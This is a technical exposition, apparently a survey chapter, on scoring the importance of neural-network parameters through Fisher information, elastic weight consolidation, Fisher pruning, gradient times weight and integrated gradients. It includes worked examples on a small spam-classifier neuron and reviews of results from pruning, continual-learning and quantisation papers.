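For the spam neuron, u_i = (y − p)x_i, where y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. Averaging u_i u_j over the neuron's own probabilities gives F_ij = p(1 − p)x_i x_j. With p = 0.731 and inputs of 1 and 2, the diagonal entries are 0.197 and 0.786, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.393. If we raise w_1 by 0.1, the estimated divergence is 0.00098, and the actual value is 0.00097.

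*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives conditions under which the Fisher matrix F can also replace the Hessian of the loss. The loss must be a negative log-likelihood, −log p_w(y | x) for the correct y, which covers the usual losses for classification and regression. Its Hessian is then F plus a second part, which multiplies the error on each example by the second derivatives of the network's raw outputs. The second part vanishes if the model fits every example perfectly, and averages out if the labels occur as often as the model predicts. So F is a good substitute for the Hessian when the model is well fitted, but may be a poor one otherwise. F needs only first derivatives, and its diagonal is never negative.

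### Sensitivity and deletion cost

Researchers use two easily confused scores based on Fisher information. F_ii alone measures sensitivity, or how far the output distribution moves for a given small change in the parameter. To estimate how much deleting the parameter changes the distribution, we put the step −w_i into the divergence formula, which gives ½F_ii w_i². The two scores rank the spam neuron's parameters in opposite orders.

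| Parameter deleted | Sensitivity, F_ii | Deletion cost, ½F_ii w_i² | Measured KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 = 3 | 0.197 | 0.885 | 1.007 |
| w_2 = −1 | 0.786 | 0.393 | 0.273 |

A small change to w_2 moves the output more than the same change to w_1, but deleting w_1 takes a step three times as long as deleting w_2. The estimated effect of deletion ranks the two weights correctly here, but it is too low for w_1 and too high for w_2.

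Sensitivity also depends on the scale of a parameter. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. This divides F_ii by 100 for the incoming weights and multiplies it by 100 for the outgoing ones, so the ranking can change even though the function has not. The estimated effect of deleting a weight, which is proportional to F_ii w_i², stays the same because w_i² changes by the opposite factor. By contrast with F_ii alone, the full Fisher matrix gives a small step the same length however we parameterise the model, as *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) states.

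### Elastic weight consolidation

Sensitivity is the right score when we don't know in advance how far a parameter will move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used it to train one network on several tasks in turn. Ordinary training on task B overwrites the weights that task A needs. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

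(λ/2) Σ_i F_ii (w_i − w_i^A)²,

where w_i^A is the parameter's value after task A and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each parameter is in effect on a spring attached to its old value, and F_ii is the stiffness of the spring.

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Task A's data make some parameter settings more probable than others, and those probabilities can serve as the starting point for task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate them with a bell curve centered on the trained weights, using F_ii as each parameter's precision (the inverse of its variance). A high F_ii means that task A's data constrain the parameter tightly.

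"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" reports tests of elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, with each new task made by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Plain training quickly lost the first task. A penalty equally strong for every weight protected the first task better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and retained the first. In a second test, a network learned ten Atari games in sequence, with its score on each game capped at 1, roughly human level. Its total score stayed below 1 with plain training, but with elastic weight consolidation it learned to play several games.

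The comparison with uniform stiffness is good evidence that the F_ii values contain information about which weights the first task needs. But the test depends on all the weights together, so the network could have retained that task even if many individual values were wrong.

*RTRA* (Nokhwal and Kumar, 2023), a faster variant of elastic weight consolidation, confuses the two scores. It uses F_ii as the importance but describes the penalty as combining sensitivity with the parameter's absolute value. The penalty contains the distance from the old value instead, so changing a weight of 0.01 can be penalized as heavily as changing a weight of 10 by the same amount.

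F_ii alone also suits compression by approximation, because this changes each weight by a different amount and sets few to zero. In *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022) replaced each large weight matrix in the language model BERT with a product of two smaller ones. They chose the smaller matrices to minimise the total squared error in the weights, with each squared error multiplied by that weight's Fisher value. This cut the model from 109.5 million parameters to 66.5 million.

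| Importance used to weight the errors | Average score on language tasks | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 80.1 |
| One Fisher value per row | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| First-order Taylor score | 63.1 | 80.4 |
| One Fisher value per weight | 66.9 | 83.1 |

The full model scored 84.1. Using a separate importance value for each weight worked better than sharing one value along each row, which suggests that the differences within a row are informative. But the two methods also used different procedures to find the matrices, so the importance values may not explain the whole gap.

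### Fisher pruning and its first-order twin

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, used the deletion cost. They started from the same Taylor expansion as Optimal Brain Damage, dropped the gradient term, and replaced the curvature with an average of squared gradients. For N examples, with g_ni the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to parameter i, their score is

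½ w_i² × (1/N) Σ_n g_ni².

The average in this formula is the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the dataset, whereas the true Fisher uses labels drawn from the model.

Theis and colleagues give a second derivation that doesn't assume the loss is at a minimum or the model is close to the data. They measure the effect of pruning as the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the pruned model's. The gradient of this divergence is exactly zero before pruning, as it was for the behavioural loss in the previous section, and its curvature is the true Fisher. They need the assumption about the data only when they use the dataset's labels in place of the model's predictions. Neither derivation keeps the gradient term, and they found that putting it back into the first made pruning worse.

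The score has an unexpected connection to gradient times weight. If we calculate gradient times weight separately for each example, square it, and average over the examples, we get

(1/N) Σ_n (w_i g_ni)² = w_i² × (1/N) Σ_n g_ni².

The right-hand side is w_i² times the empirical Fisher, which is exactly twice the Fisher pruning score. So this score, which its users describe as first-order, ranks single weights identically to Fisher pruning, which its users describe as second-order. Agreement between them in an experiment would therefore not be evidence that either is correct. Fisher pruning also has no information about curvature that gradient times weight lacks, because both use the same per-example gradients.

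The identity depends on squaring each example's value before averaging. Averaging absolute values, or averaging the gradients first, can rank parameters differently. The identity applies to single weights, whereas Theis and colleagues experimented on feature maps. They multiplied each map by a switch set to 1 and scored the map as half the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that switch. They then pruned ten maps at a time, without retraining, from a network that predicts where people look in an image. Fisher pruning did as well as Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 first-order method, which takes absolute values instead of squares. Ranking maps by their average activity or the size of their weights did badly.

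### True and empirical Fisher

The true and empirical Fisher can differ enormously. Take a logistic neuron with a single input of 1, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.01 for the correct label and −0.99 for the wrong one. The true Fisher weights the two squares by the model's probabilities:

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099.

The empirical Fisher uses only the label in the dataset. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.99, the empirical Fisher is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller than the true Fisher of 0.0099. If the dataset had the other label, the empirical Fisher would be 0.99² = 0.9801, which is 99 times too large. Averaged over many such examples, the two versions agree if 1% of the examples have the less likely label, as the model predicts. When a network has fitted all its training labels, none of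 the training examples have the less likely label, so the empirical Fisher is too small.

The empirical Fisher undervalues the weights behind the model's most confident correct answers, which can change how weights rank. For a correct prediction, the true value is 99 times the empirical value when the predicted probability is 0.99, but only 1.5 times when it is 0.6. Suppose that weight A has an input of 6 on a correct prediction with a probability of 0.99, and weight B has an input of 1 on a correct prediction with a probability of 0.6. The true Fisher values are 0.356 for A and 0.24 for B, but the empirical values are 0.0036 and 0.16, so B ranks above A.

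Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher is a poor guide to curvature. Its labels don't come from the model, so despite its name it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix. With a squared-error loss, it multiplies each example's contribution by the squared error, so it goes to zero as the fit improves, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. Defenders had argued that the two matrices converge once the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues answer that this requires a model that can match the real distribution of labels and enough data for the model's capacity, and that large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly rarely have enough data. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a curvature matrix.

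Most of the evidence from Kunstner and colleagues concerns optimisation, where the inverse of the matrix sets the direction of each training step. A bad direction does not prove that the diagonal ranks weights badly. But the vanishing values do cause problems when people use them as importance scores. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the importance of a weight in a classifier's last layer contains the squared gap between prediction and label, which disappears as the model becomes confident and correct. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), computing the values after training had converged made the penalty about one ten-thousandth the size of the main loss, too small to have any effect. Computing them at the tenth pass through the data, before the gradients had shrunk, fixed this.

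The true Fisher also goes to zero as the model becomes certain, though more slowly than the empirical Fisher. For a logistic neuron, it is proportional to p(1 − p). If the neuron with p = 0.99 has a single weight of 4.6, deleting that weight lowers the probability to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.637. The true Fisher gives an estimate of 0.105 and the empirical Fisher gives 0.001. Both estimates are too low because they are based on the flat part of the curve around the trained weight, and deletion moves the neuron well outside that part.

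### Whether the approximation matters in practice

Computing the true Fisher exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible label, which is impractical for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher.

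*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared several ways of computing the Fisher information. Each was used in elastic weight consolidation, with the penalty strength tuned separately. On an easy digit benchmark, each reached a best accuracy of about 99%. The harder test split the CIFAR-10 photographs into five tasks of two classes each.

| Fisher values used in the penalty | Accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
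|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training examples | 84.91% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 84.57% | 668 |
| One label drawn from the model | 83.77% | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28% | 817 |
| Empirical, batches of 128 summed before squaring | 83.38% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that computing exact values on fewer examples is better than approximating the labels. The advantage over the empirical Fisher is 1.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true advantage may be smaller. Every version scored at least 13 points higher than using no penalty.

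The batched version is the crudest, and van de Ven suspects it is the most common because popular software libraries for continual learning use it. It adds up the gradients in a batch and then squares the total, so gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 give zero, whereas squaring first gives 0.18. The two orders have the same expected value when labels are drawn from the model, because the cross terms average out, but not when the labels come from the dataset.

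In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) avoided the need to compute Fisher values. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for each parameter. They substituted these averages for the empirical Fisher in six procedures that depend on it. Computing the Fisher values had taken from a few seconds to about 14 hours, while loading Adam's averages took less than a second.

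The substitute performed about as well as the original. It was slightly worse for pruning 75% of an image classifier's parameters and better for merging several fine-tuned language models into one. It gave almost the same results when used to choose which half of BERT's fine-tuned weights to keep, with the rest reset to their values before fine-tuning. In elastic weight consolidation on a split of the CIFAR-100 photographs, accuracy was 75.3% with the substitute and 76.0% with the empirical Fisher. The substitute's accuracy fell to 61.5% when the penalty's strength was not adjusted, because its relative values were good enough for the task but their overall scale was not.

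These results reasonably support using the empirical Fisher as a practical tool, but they are weaker evidence that it ranks individual weights correctly. The pruning test compared it only with random deletion, which is easy to beat, and none of the six tests included the true Fisher or measured the effects of deletion. If two rather different sets of importance scores work equally well, the task may not need an accurate ranking.

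Recent work on language models mostly uses the empirical version of Fisher information. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts a model has learned, computes it from 1,000 exam questions and assigns a fixed importance to each weight in the matrices it edits. *MixSD* (2026) uses 979 examples to measure how far training moves a model's sensitive weights. It processes one example at a time and converts gradients to a higher-precision format before squaring them, because very small squares would otherwise round to zero. It also adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer before taking the gradient, so opposite effects on two words can cancel within one example.

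### What the diagonal and the average leave out

All these scores keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix because the full matrix, like the Hessian, is too large to store for a language model, as *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) points out. The missing entries describe how parameters interact. Deleting both of the spam neuron's parameters gives a measured divergence of 0.111. The full Fisher matrix predicts 0.098, but the diagonal estimates for deleting each one add up to 1.278, more than eleven times the measured value. The two parameters push the output in opposite directions, so deleting one offsets much of the effect of deleting the other.

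*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates the Fisher matrix with one built from a single direction in parameter space, rather than with its diagonal. This approximation includes interactions along that direction, and the paper argues that it works better for continual learning in image-generating models. But it describes a combination of parameters, so it is less useful for assigning a value to each weight.

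A Fisher value, like an average of measured effects, combines how large a weight's slope is with how often that slope occurs. A slope of 3 on one example in a hundred and 0 on the rest gives the same empirical Fisher value, 0.09, as a slope of 0.3 on every example.

Squaring also erases the sign, so a weight whose slopes cancel across examples can score as high as one whose slopes all agree. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) proves a related bound for the true Fisher. The size of a parameter's expected training gradient is at most √F_ii times a constant that depends on the training objective. If the constant is moderate, a small Fisher value therefore guarantees a small expected gradient, but the expected gradient can also be small when the Fisher value is large. We need the slope before squaring to find out whether a weight raises or lowers a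 particular output.

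## Local slope as importance: gradient times weight

Gradient times weight keeps the sign that Fisher information loses by squaring the gradient. It estimates whether the output would rise or fall without a given parameter, and by how much. It also needs about the least computation of any score that takes the model's data into account.

### Scoring every parameter in one backward pass

The score is the gradient term of the Taylor estimate for deleting one parameter:

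deletion effect ≈ −w_i g_i.

Gradient times weight follows the tangent line at the trained value all the way to zero. Backpropagation computes every g_i at once, so scoring a model with three billion parameters on one input takes a forward pass, a backward pass and three billion multiplications. Estimating curvature as well requires more computation. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues found that their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage, which uses curvature, took 30 times as long to estimate importance as their gradient-based method, although they noted that a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

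The idea slightly predates Optimal Brain Damage. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky proposed measuring the relevance of whole units, both to understand a network and to trim it. In *Neural Smithing* (1999), Reed and Marks define this relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output by a gate, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for an absent one, and took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate, so they didn't have to remove each unit in turn.

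*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight w_i by a gate c_i. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to c_i at c_i = 1 is w_i g_i. This score therefore measures how the output responds to a proportional change in the weight, while g_i alone measures how it responds to adding a fixed amount.

In the spam neuron, w_2 has the steeper slope, but w_1 ranks first on the proportional measure. Shrinking w_1 by 1% lowers the probability by 0.0059, while shrinking w_2 by 1% raises it by 0.0039. Deletion shrinks a weight by 100%, so the proportional measure is a more natural starting point than the slope for estimating the effect of deletion.

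A proportional measure also doesn't depend on how a network divides its scale between layers. The ReLU rescaling that changes F_ii a hundredfold multiplies each weight and divides its gradient by the same factor, so every product w_i g_i stays the same.

### Signed, absolute, squared and summed scores

| Form | Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | −w_i g_i | The change in the output function on deletion, including its direction |
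| Absolute | Size of w_i g_i | The size of that change |
| Squared | (w_i g_i)² | The square of that change |
| Added over a filter, then squared | (Σ w_s g_s)² | The squared change on removing the whole filter |
| Squared, then added over a filter | Σ (w_s g_s)² | The total of the separate squared changes |

Lee and colleagues use the absolute value because they prune before training. A weight that strongly raises the loss at that stage is worth keeping, since training can still change it. They also divide every score by the total, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the absolute score to find the parts of an image network that a particular feature depends on.

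The two filter versions differ because the weights' effects can cancel. If a filter has three weights with products of 5, −4 and 1, adding first gives 2² = 4, while squaring first gives 42. Removing the filter deletes all three weights together, so 4 is the proper first-order estimate of the squared effect. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues showed that a single gate on the filter gives the same value as adding first, because the derivative with respect to the gate is the sum of the products for the filter's weights and bias. The sum of squares, 42, measures how sensitive the filter's weights are individually.

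### When the estimate is exact

The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the chosen weight as that weight goes from its trained value to zero and the other weights stay fixed. A ReLU network's logit meets this condition as long as no unit switches on or off along the way.

An example network has inputs of 1 and 2, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. Hidden unit A has the spam neuron's weights, 3 and −1, so its weighted sum is 1 and it outputs 1. Hidden unit B has weights 1 and 0.5, so its weighted sum is 2 and it outputs 2. The output weights are 2 for A and 1 for B, which gives a logit of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

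| Weight | Value | Gradient | Estimated deletion effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 3 | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Input 2 to A | −1 | 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Input 1 to B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| A to output | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| B to output | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Five of the six estimates are exact. The estimate for the weight of 3 fails because unit A switches off once that weight falls to 2. Below that, the logit stays at 2 while the tangent line keeps falling. Flat stretches like this, called saturation, are one reason first-order estimates fail.

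In a wide layer, one weight usually supplies a small share of its unit's input, so deleting it often leaves the unit in the same state. Deleting thousands of weights together is much more likely to switch units. Even if no unit switches, the estimate is exact only for the logit. The probability and the loss are curved functions of the logit, so their estimates have some error. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, which makes even the logit slightly curved.

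### Why each layer's scores add up to the output

In the example, the products w_i g_i for the first layer are 6, −4, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, the value of the logit. The products for the second layer are 2 and 2, which also add up to 4. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) that these products have the same total in every layer of a bias-free ReLU network. If the output function is a logit, that total equals the logit.

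The proof goes unit by unit. Suppose a unit receives z and outputs φ(z). An incoming weight w_k that carries x_k has gradient x_k times ∂f/∂z, so the gradient-times-weight products for all the incoming weights add up to z times ∂f/∂z. Similarly, the products for the outgoing weights add up to φ(z) times ∂f/∂φ. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂z equals φ′(z) times ∂f/∂φ, so the two sums match whenever φ(z) = φ′(z)z. This holds for ReLU, because both sides equal z when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. In the example, unit A's incoming products add up to 6 − 4 = 2, and its outgoing products also add up to 2. Applying this to each unit in turn shows that the total is preserved through the network to the output.

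For a logit, a layer's total equals the amount of logit that disappears when we delete the whole layer. This is because no ReLU unit switches as we shrink all the layer's weights by the same factor until they reach zero, so the logit falls in a straight line. The effects of deleting the weights one at a time don't add up to this total. In the first layer they are −2, +4, −1 and −1, which sum to zero, although deleting the layer removes 4.

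Biases and normalisation change the result. With biases, a layer's weights account for only part of the output, and the biases in that layer and later ones account for the rest. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input to a standard average and spread, so multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by the same positive number has no effect. The products for those weights therefore sum to zero.

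If every layer has the same total, the average score in a layer is inversely proportional to its size. Weights in a layer of 100,000 have an average score one hundredth of that in a layer of 1,000. A single pass of pruning across the whole network can therefore delete the entire largest layer and cut the input off from the output. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer-collapse. The law isn't exact for SNIP's absolute scores, but Tanaka's team measured the same inverse relation in VGG-19, an image network, even with batch normalisation.

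A low average score in a large layer may be accurate, because one weight among 100,000 may have little effect. But each score estimates the effect of deleting a single weight, and the trouble comes from using these scores to delete most of a layer at once. Recomputing the scores after each small round of pruning helps, because the surviving weights in a shrunken layer receive higher scores. Recomputing delayed layer-collapse in SNIP but did not prevent it.

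### Pruning before training

Lee and colleagues tested the score by pruning networks at their random starting weights and then training the remaining weights. For the MNIST digits, they computed the scores from 100 examples. A network with 267,000 parameters had a test error of 1.7% unpruned, 1.6% with 95% of its weights removed and 2.4% with 98% removed. On CIFAR-10, a network with 15 million parameters had an error of 8.26% unpruned and 8.00% with 97% of its parameters removed.

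Lee and colleagues also computed the scores from images of a single digit and plotted which first-layer weights survived. The surviving weights traced the shape of the digit, which they took as clear evidence that the method removes unimportant connections. But a first-layer weight's gradient contains the value of its pixel as a factor. If blank pixels have the value zero, every weight attached to a pixel that is always blank gets a score of zero, and the digit's shape appears automatically. The plots don't show whether the score correctly ranks weights attached to the same pixel.

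In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested the choice of individual weights more directly. They removed the same number of weights from each layer as SNIP did, but shuffled which ones. Accuracy after training was as good or better, so SNIP's choice of individual weights could be replaced by a choice of how much to prune from each layer. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) suggests that this is partly because shuffling barely changes the distribution of the remaining weights' values.

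Tanaka and colleagues give further reason to doubt that SNIP's results depend on accurate scores for single weights. Their method, SynFlow, replaces the loss with a sum over all paths through the network, where each path contributes the product of its weights' absolute values. It uses no data, so it cannot measure importance to any particular task. Yet it was competitive with SNIP at moderate levels of pruning and did better when fewer than about 3% of the weights remained.

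Shuffling does not harm SynFlow's accuracy much either, at least in convolutional networks at moderate levels of pruning. Tanaka and colleagues reply that their method is meant to divide the pruning sensibly between layers, which is hard in itself. They also cite unpublished results in which shuffling mattered more for fully connected networks.

These findings make SNIP's good results weak evidence for gradient times weight as a measure of individual weights in a trained model. They don't show that the score misjudges deletion effects, because an estimate can be accurate for a random network and still be irrelevant to what that network learns later.

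### When the average gradient is zero

The average signed score also cannot rank parameters if the model has been trained to a minimum of the training loss. The average gradient is zero there, so the average score is zero for every parameter. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the gradient term for the same reason.

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues replied that the gradients for separate examples can still be large when their average is zero. Suppose two weights have these products on four training examples:

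| Weight | Products w_i g_i | Average | Average absolute value | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The plain averages cannot distinguish the weights, but averaging the products' absolute values or squares gives A a much higher score. If the products follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Molchanov and colleagues argue that this spread indicates how stable the loss is when the network changes. They scored feature maps, using the map's activation in place of the weight.

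Averaging absolute values makes the score an estimate of how much deleting a parameter changes the loss on individual examples, whereas the rise in average loss at a minimum comes from curvature. The two can still be correlated, because averaging the squares gives twice the Fisher pruning score, which approximates that rise. Like the empirical Fisher, both averages shrink towards zero when a model fits every example with near certainty. A logit's signed score remains informative because training did not minimise the logit.

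Squaring before averaging over examples may matter less than the argument suggests. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues compared per-example gradients with gradients averaged over small batches and were surprised to find that the per-example version was no better at pruning filters. They suspected that using per-example gradients had also changed how scores combined within a filter. For single weights, the choice should make little difference if the true average gradient is zero and the examples in a batch are independent. The expected square of a batch average is then the average per-example square divided by the batch size, so every weight's score shrinks by the same factor and, with enough batches, the ranking stays the same.

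### Weight-adjusted gradients in language models

Datta and colleagues applied the signed score to language models and called it the weight-adjusted gradient (WAG). Their formula is −w_i g_i with the loss as the output function, so a parameter's WAG value is the predicted change in the loss if that parameter is deleted.

They also interpret the score using the logarithm of each weight's size, u_i = log |w_i|. The derivative of the loss with respect to u_i is w_i g_i. Raising u_i by 0.01 makes the weight about 1% larger, so this is the same proportional measure as before. They prove that, among all small proportional changes of the same overall size, the loss rises fastest when each weight's percentage change is proportional to its score. They use this to explain why removing high-scoring weights breaks a model. But the theorem covers only small changes, and deleting a weight is a large one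 because it sends log |w_i| to minus infinity.

In their main experiment, Datta and colleagues scored every weight in the attention and feedforward layers of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. They set the selected weights to zero, a few thousand at a time, and tested the models on two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and HumanEval+), school mathematics (GSM8K) and commonsense questions (HellaSwag). LLaMA3.2-3B's accuracy fell to near zero on most of these tests after it lost about 1,500 weights, or one in every two million.

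Deleting the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by weight alone did not cause consistent collapse, whether the criterion was the lowest, highest or largest absolute values. In one mathematics problem, Greg and his three siblings share $20. Qwen3-4B repeated "Greg" endlessly after losing the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute WAG, but answered correctly after losing 8,000 chosen by any of the six gradient or weight criteria.

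This is good evidence that the product identifies critical sets of weights that neither factor identifies alone. It is weaker evidence about individual weights, because Datta and colleagues deleted the weights together. Most of the selected weights were in the last layer, so interactions between them could be strong. In one case, the last layer contained 6,665 of the selected weights, out of 224 million. The extreme scores were also in different places from the high average scores, which Datta and colleagues found in the early and middle layers.

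### Choosing which weights to store precisely

Datta and colleagues also used the score for quantisation. They divided each weight matrix into groups of 128 columns, kept the top-scoring 5% or 10% of groups at 16 bits per weight and stored the rest at 4 bits. A group's WAG score was the average absolute value of its weights' scores. They compared WAG with other scores, including the layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon score from SparseGPT.

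The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved, averaged over both problem sets and both storage budgets. The ± values are standard errors over three runs.

| How they chose the groups | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.22 ± 2.36 | 52.29 ± 0.15 |
| Magnitude | 29.67 ± 1.66 | 52.69 ± 0.37 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 34.76 ± 0.54 | 52.44 ± 1.50 |
| WAG | 35.21 ± 1.63 | 53.25 ± 1.25 |
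| Optimal Brain Surgeon and WAG combined | 36.13 ± 0.40 | 53.61 ± 0.22 |

WAG beats Optimal Brain Surgeon by 0.45 points on LLaMA3.2-3B and 0.81 on Gemma3-12B. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of WAG's own result, so the experiment doesn't show that either score is better. WAG beats random selection by six points on LLaMA3.2-3B, about twice the standard error of the difference, but by only one point on Gemma3-12B, which could be chance. The combined score does best on both models, and the evidence that it improves on random selection is stronger.

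The test also provides little evidence about single weights. A matrix with 3,072 columns has only 24 groups, so a 5% budget preserves about one group. The WAG scores used gradients from the task's evaluation data, while Optimal Brain Surgeon used only the inputs to each layer, so WAG had more information about the task.

### Negative scores and model collapse

Datta and colleagues' masking results conflict with the most literal reading of their formula. Under that reading, deleting a weight with a negative WAG value should lower the loss, so the weights with the most negative values should be the best ones to remove. Yet removing them also severely damaged the models. After losing its 4,000 lowest-scoring weights, Qwen3-4B answered a programming problem with empty comment markers and no code.

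Datta and colleagues reported task accuracy after masking, not loss, so it is an inference that the prediction failed. The loss depends on the probability the model gives each word in a reference answer, given the correct words before it. To score on these tasks, the model must write the whole answer itself, and one bad word can make everything after it wrong. So the loss might have fallen while accuracy collapsed, although this seems unlikely for a model that can no longer write any code.

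If the loss did rise, curvature is a likely reason. The average of a weight's squared products is at least as large as the square of their average. A weight with a large positive or negative WAG value therefore also has a large Fisher pruning score, which estimates how much curvature would raise the loss if the weight were deleted. That rise could exceed the predicted fall in the loss, and interactions between thousands of deleted weights could add to it. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues had similar trouble with signed Optimal Brain Damage scores for filters. The squared scores agreed well with measured importance, but pruning by the signed scores worked badly because removing filters with negative scores made the network unstable.

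The sign may still carry some information. On the problem about Greg, Qwen3-4B repeated a single digit after its 8,000 highest-scoring weights were removed, but removing the 8,000 lowest-scoring ones left it fluent, and it only divided the money by three instead of four. One example can't establish a difference, and further tests could also show where the estimate fails. Removing the lowest-scoring weights one at a time, then together, and measuring the loss each time would show whether the estimate has the wrong sign even for individual weights or goes wrong only when they interact.

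## Credit along a path as importance: integrated gradients over parameters

Gradient times weight uses only the slope at the trained parameters. Integrated gradients in parameter space use the slope at many points along a path from a baseline to the trained parameters. Each parameter gets credit for its share of the change in output along that path, and the shares add up exactly to the total.

### The formula and why the scores add up

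Let b be the baseline, a full set of reference values for the parameters. The straight line from b to the trained parameters w consists of the points b + α(w − b), with α running from 0 to 1. The score for parameter i is

(w_i − b_i) × average over α of g_i(b + α(w − b)).

The scores sum to f(w) − f(b), a property called completeness. To prove it, let α rise by a tiny amount dα. Parameter i then moves by (w_i − b_i)dα, which changes the output by g_i(w_i − b_i)dα. By the chain rule, adding these changes over all the parameters gives the whole change in f during the step. Adding the steps from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(w) − f(b), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding over the steps first gives each parameter's score, and the scores sum to the same total because the order of addition doesn't matter.

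With a baseline of zero, the spam neuron's logit rises from 0 to 1 along the line, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731.

| Parameter | Gradient times weight | Integrated gradients from zero | Fall in probability on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 = 3 | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| w_2 = −1 | −0.393 | −0.462 | −0.222 |
| Sum | 0.197 | 0.231 | 0.390 |

Unlike the gradient-times-weight scores, the integrated gradients add up to the correct total of 0.231. But for both parameters, gradient times weight is closer to the measured effect of deletion. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the correct total, so any one score can still be an inaccurate estimate of the effect of deleting that parameter.

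### Approximating the average

In practice we measure the slopes at m points along the line and average them:

score ≈ (w_i − b_i) × (1/m) Σ_k g_i(b + (k/m)(w − b)), for k = 1 to m.

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, which give the slopes for all the parameters at once, so m points take about m times as much computation as gradient times weight. For a large model, even 50 points take far less computation than deleting every parameter in turn.

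The trapezoidal rule is more accurate than the simple average because it includes both ends of the line at half weight. For the spam neuron with two steps, the simple average gives a total of 0.216 and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.229, while the exact value is 0.231. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *IGU-LoRA* that the trapezoidal error for a parameter measured from zero is at most |w_i|C/(12m²), where m is the number of steps and C limits how sharply the slope bends along the path. Doubling the number of steps cuts this error bound to a quarter. The proof requires a smooth slope, but in a ReLU network the slope can jump when a unit switches on or off.

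Completeness also lets us check the scores with little compute, by comparing their sum with f(w) − f(b). A large gap means that m is too small, but a small gap is weaker evidence that m is large enough, because errors in different parameters' scores can cancel.

### Karnin's pruning sensitivities

The idea of adding up slopes along a path is almost as old as Optimal Brain Damage. Karnin (1990), in *A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks*, estimated how much the error depends on including each connection, using records kept during a single training run. Urolagin, Prema and colleagues (2012), in *Multilayer Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Network Integrated with Sensitivity Based Connection Pruning Method*, write out the derivation. The exact deletion effect is an integral of the slope as one weight moves between zero and its final value, with every other weight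 at its final value. Training never follows that line, so Karnin used the path that training does follow, on which all the weights move together:

S_i = −[Σ_n g_i(n) Δw_i(n)] × w_i / (w_i − w_i⁰).

Here Δw_i(n) is the weight's change at training step n, w_i⁰ is its initial value and w_i is its final value. The sum is the weight's credit along the training path. This credit covers only the distance the weight moved during training, so the ratio scales it up or down to match the weight's final distance from zero. If a weight goes from 0.5 to 2 and its steps account for a fall of 0.3 in the error, its sensitivity is 0.3 × 2/1.5 = 0.4.

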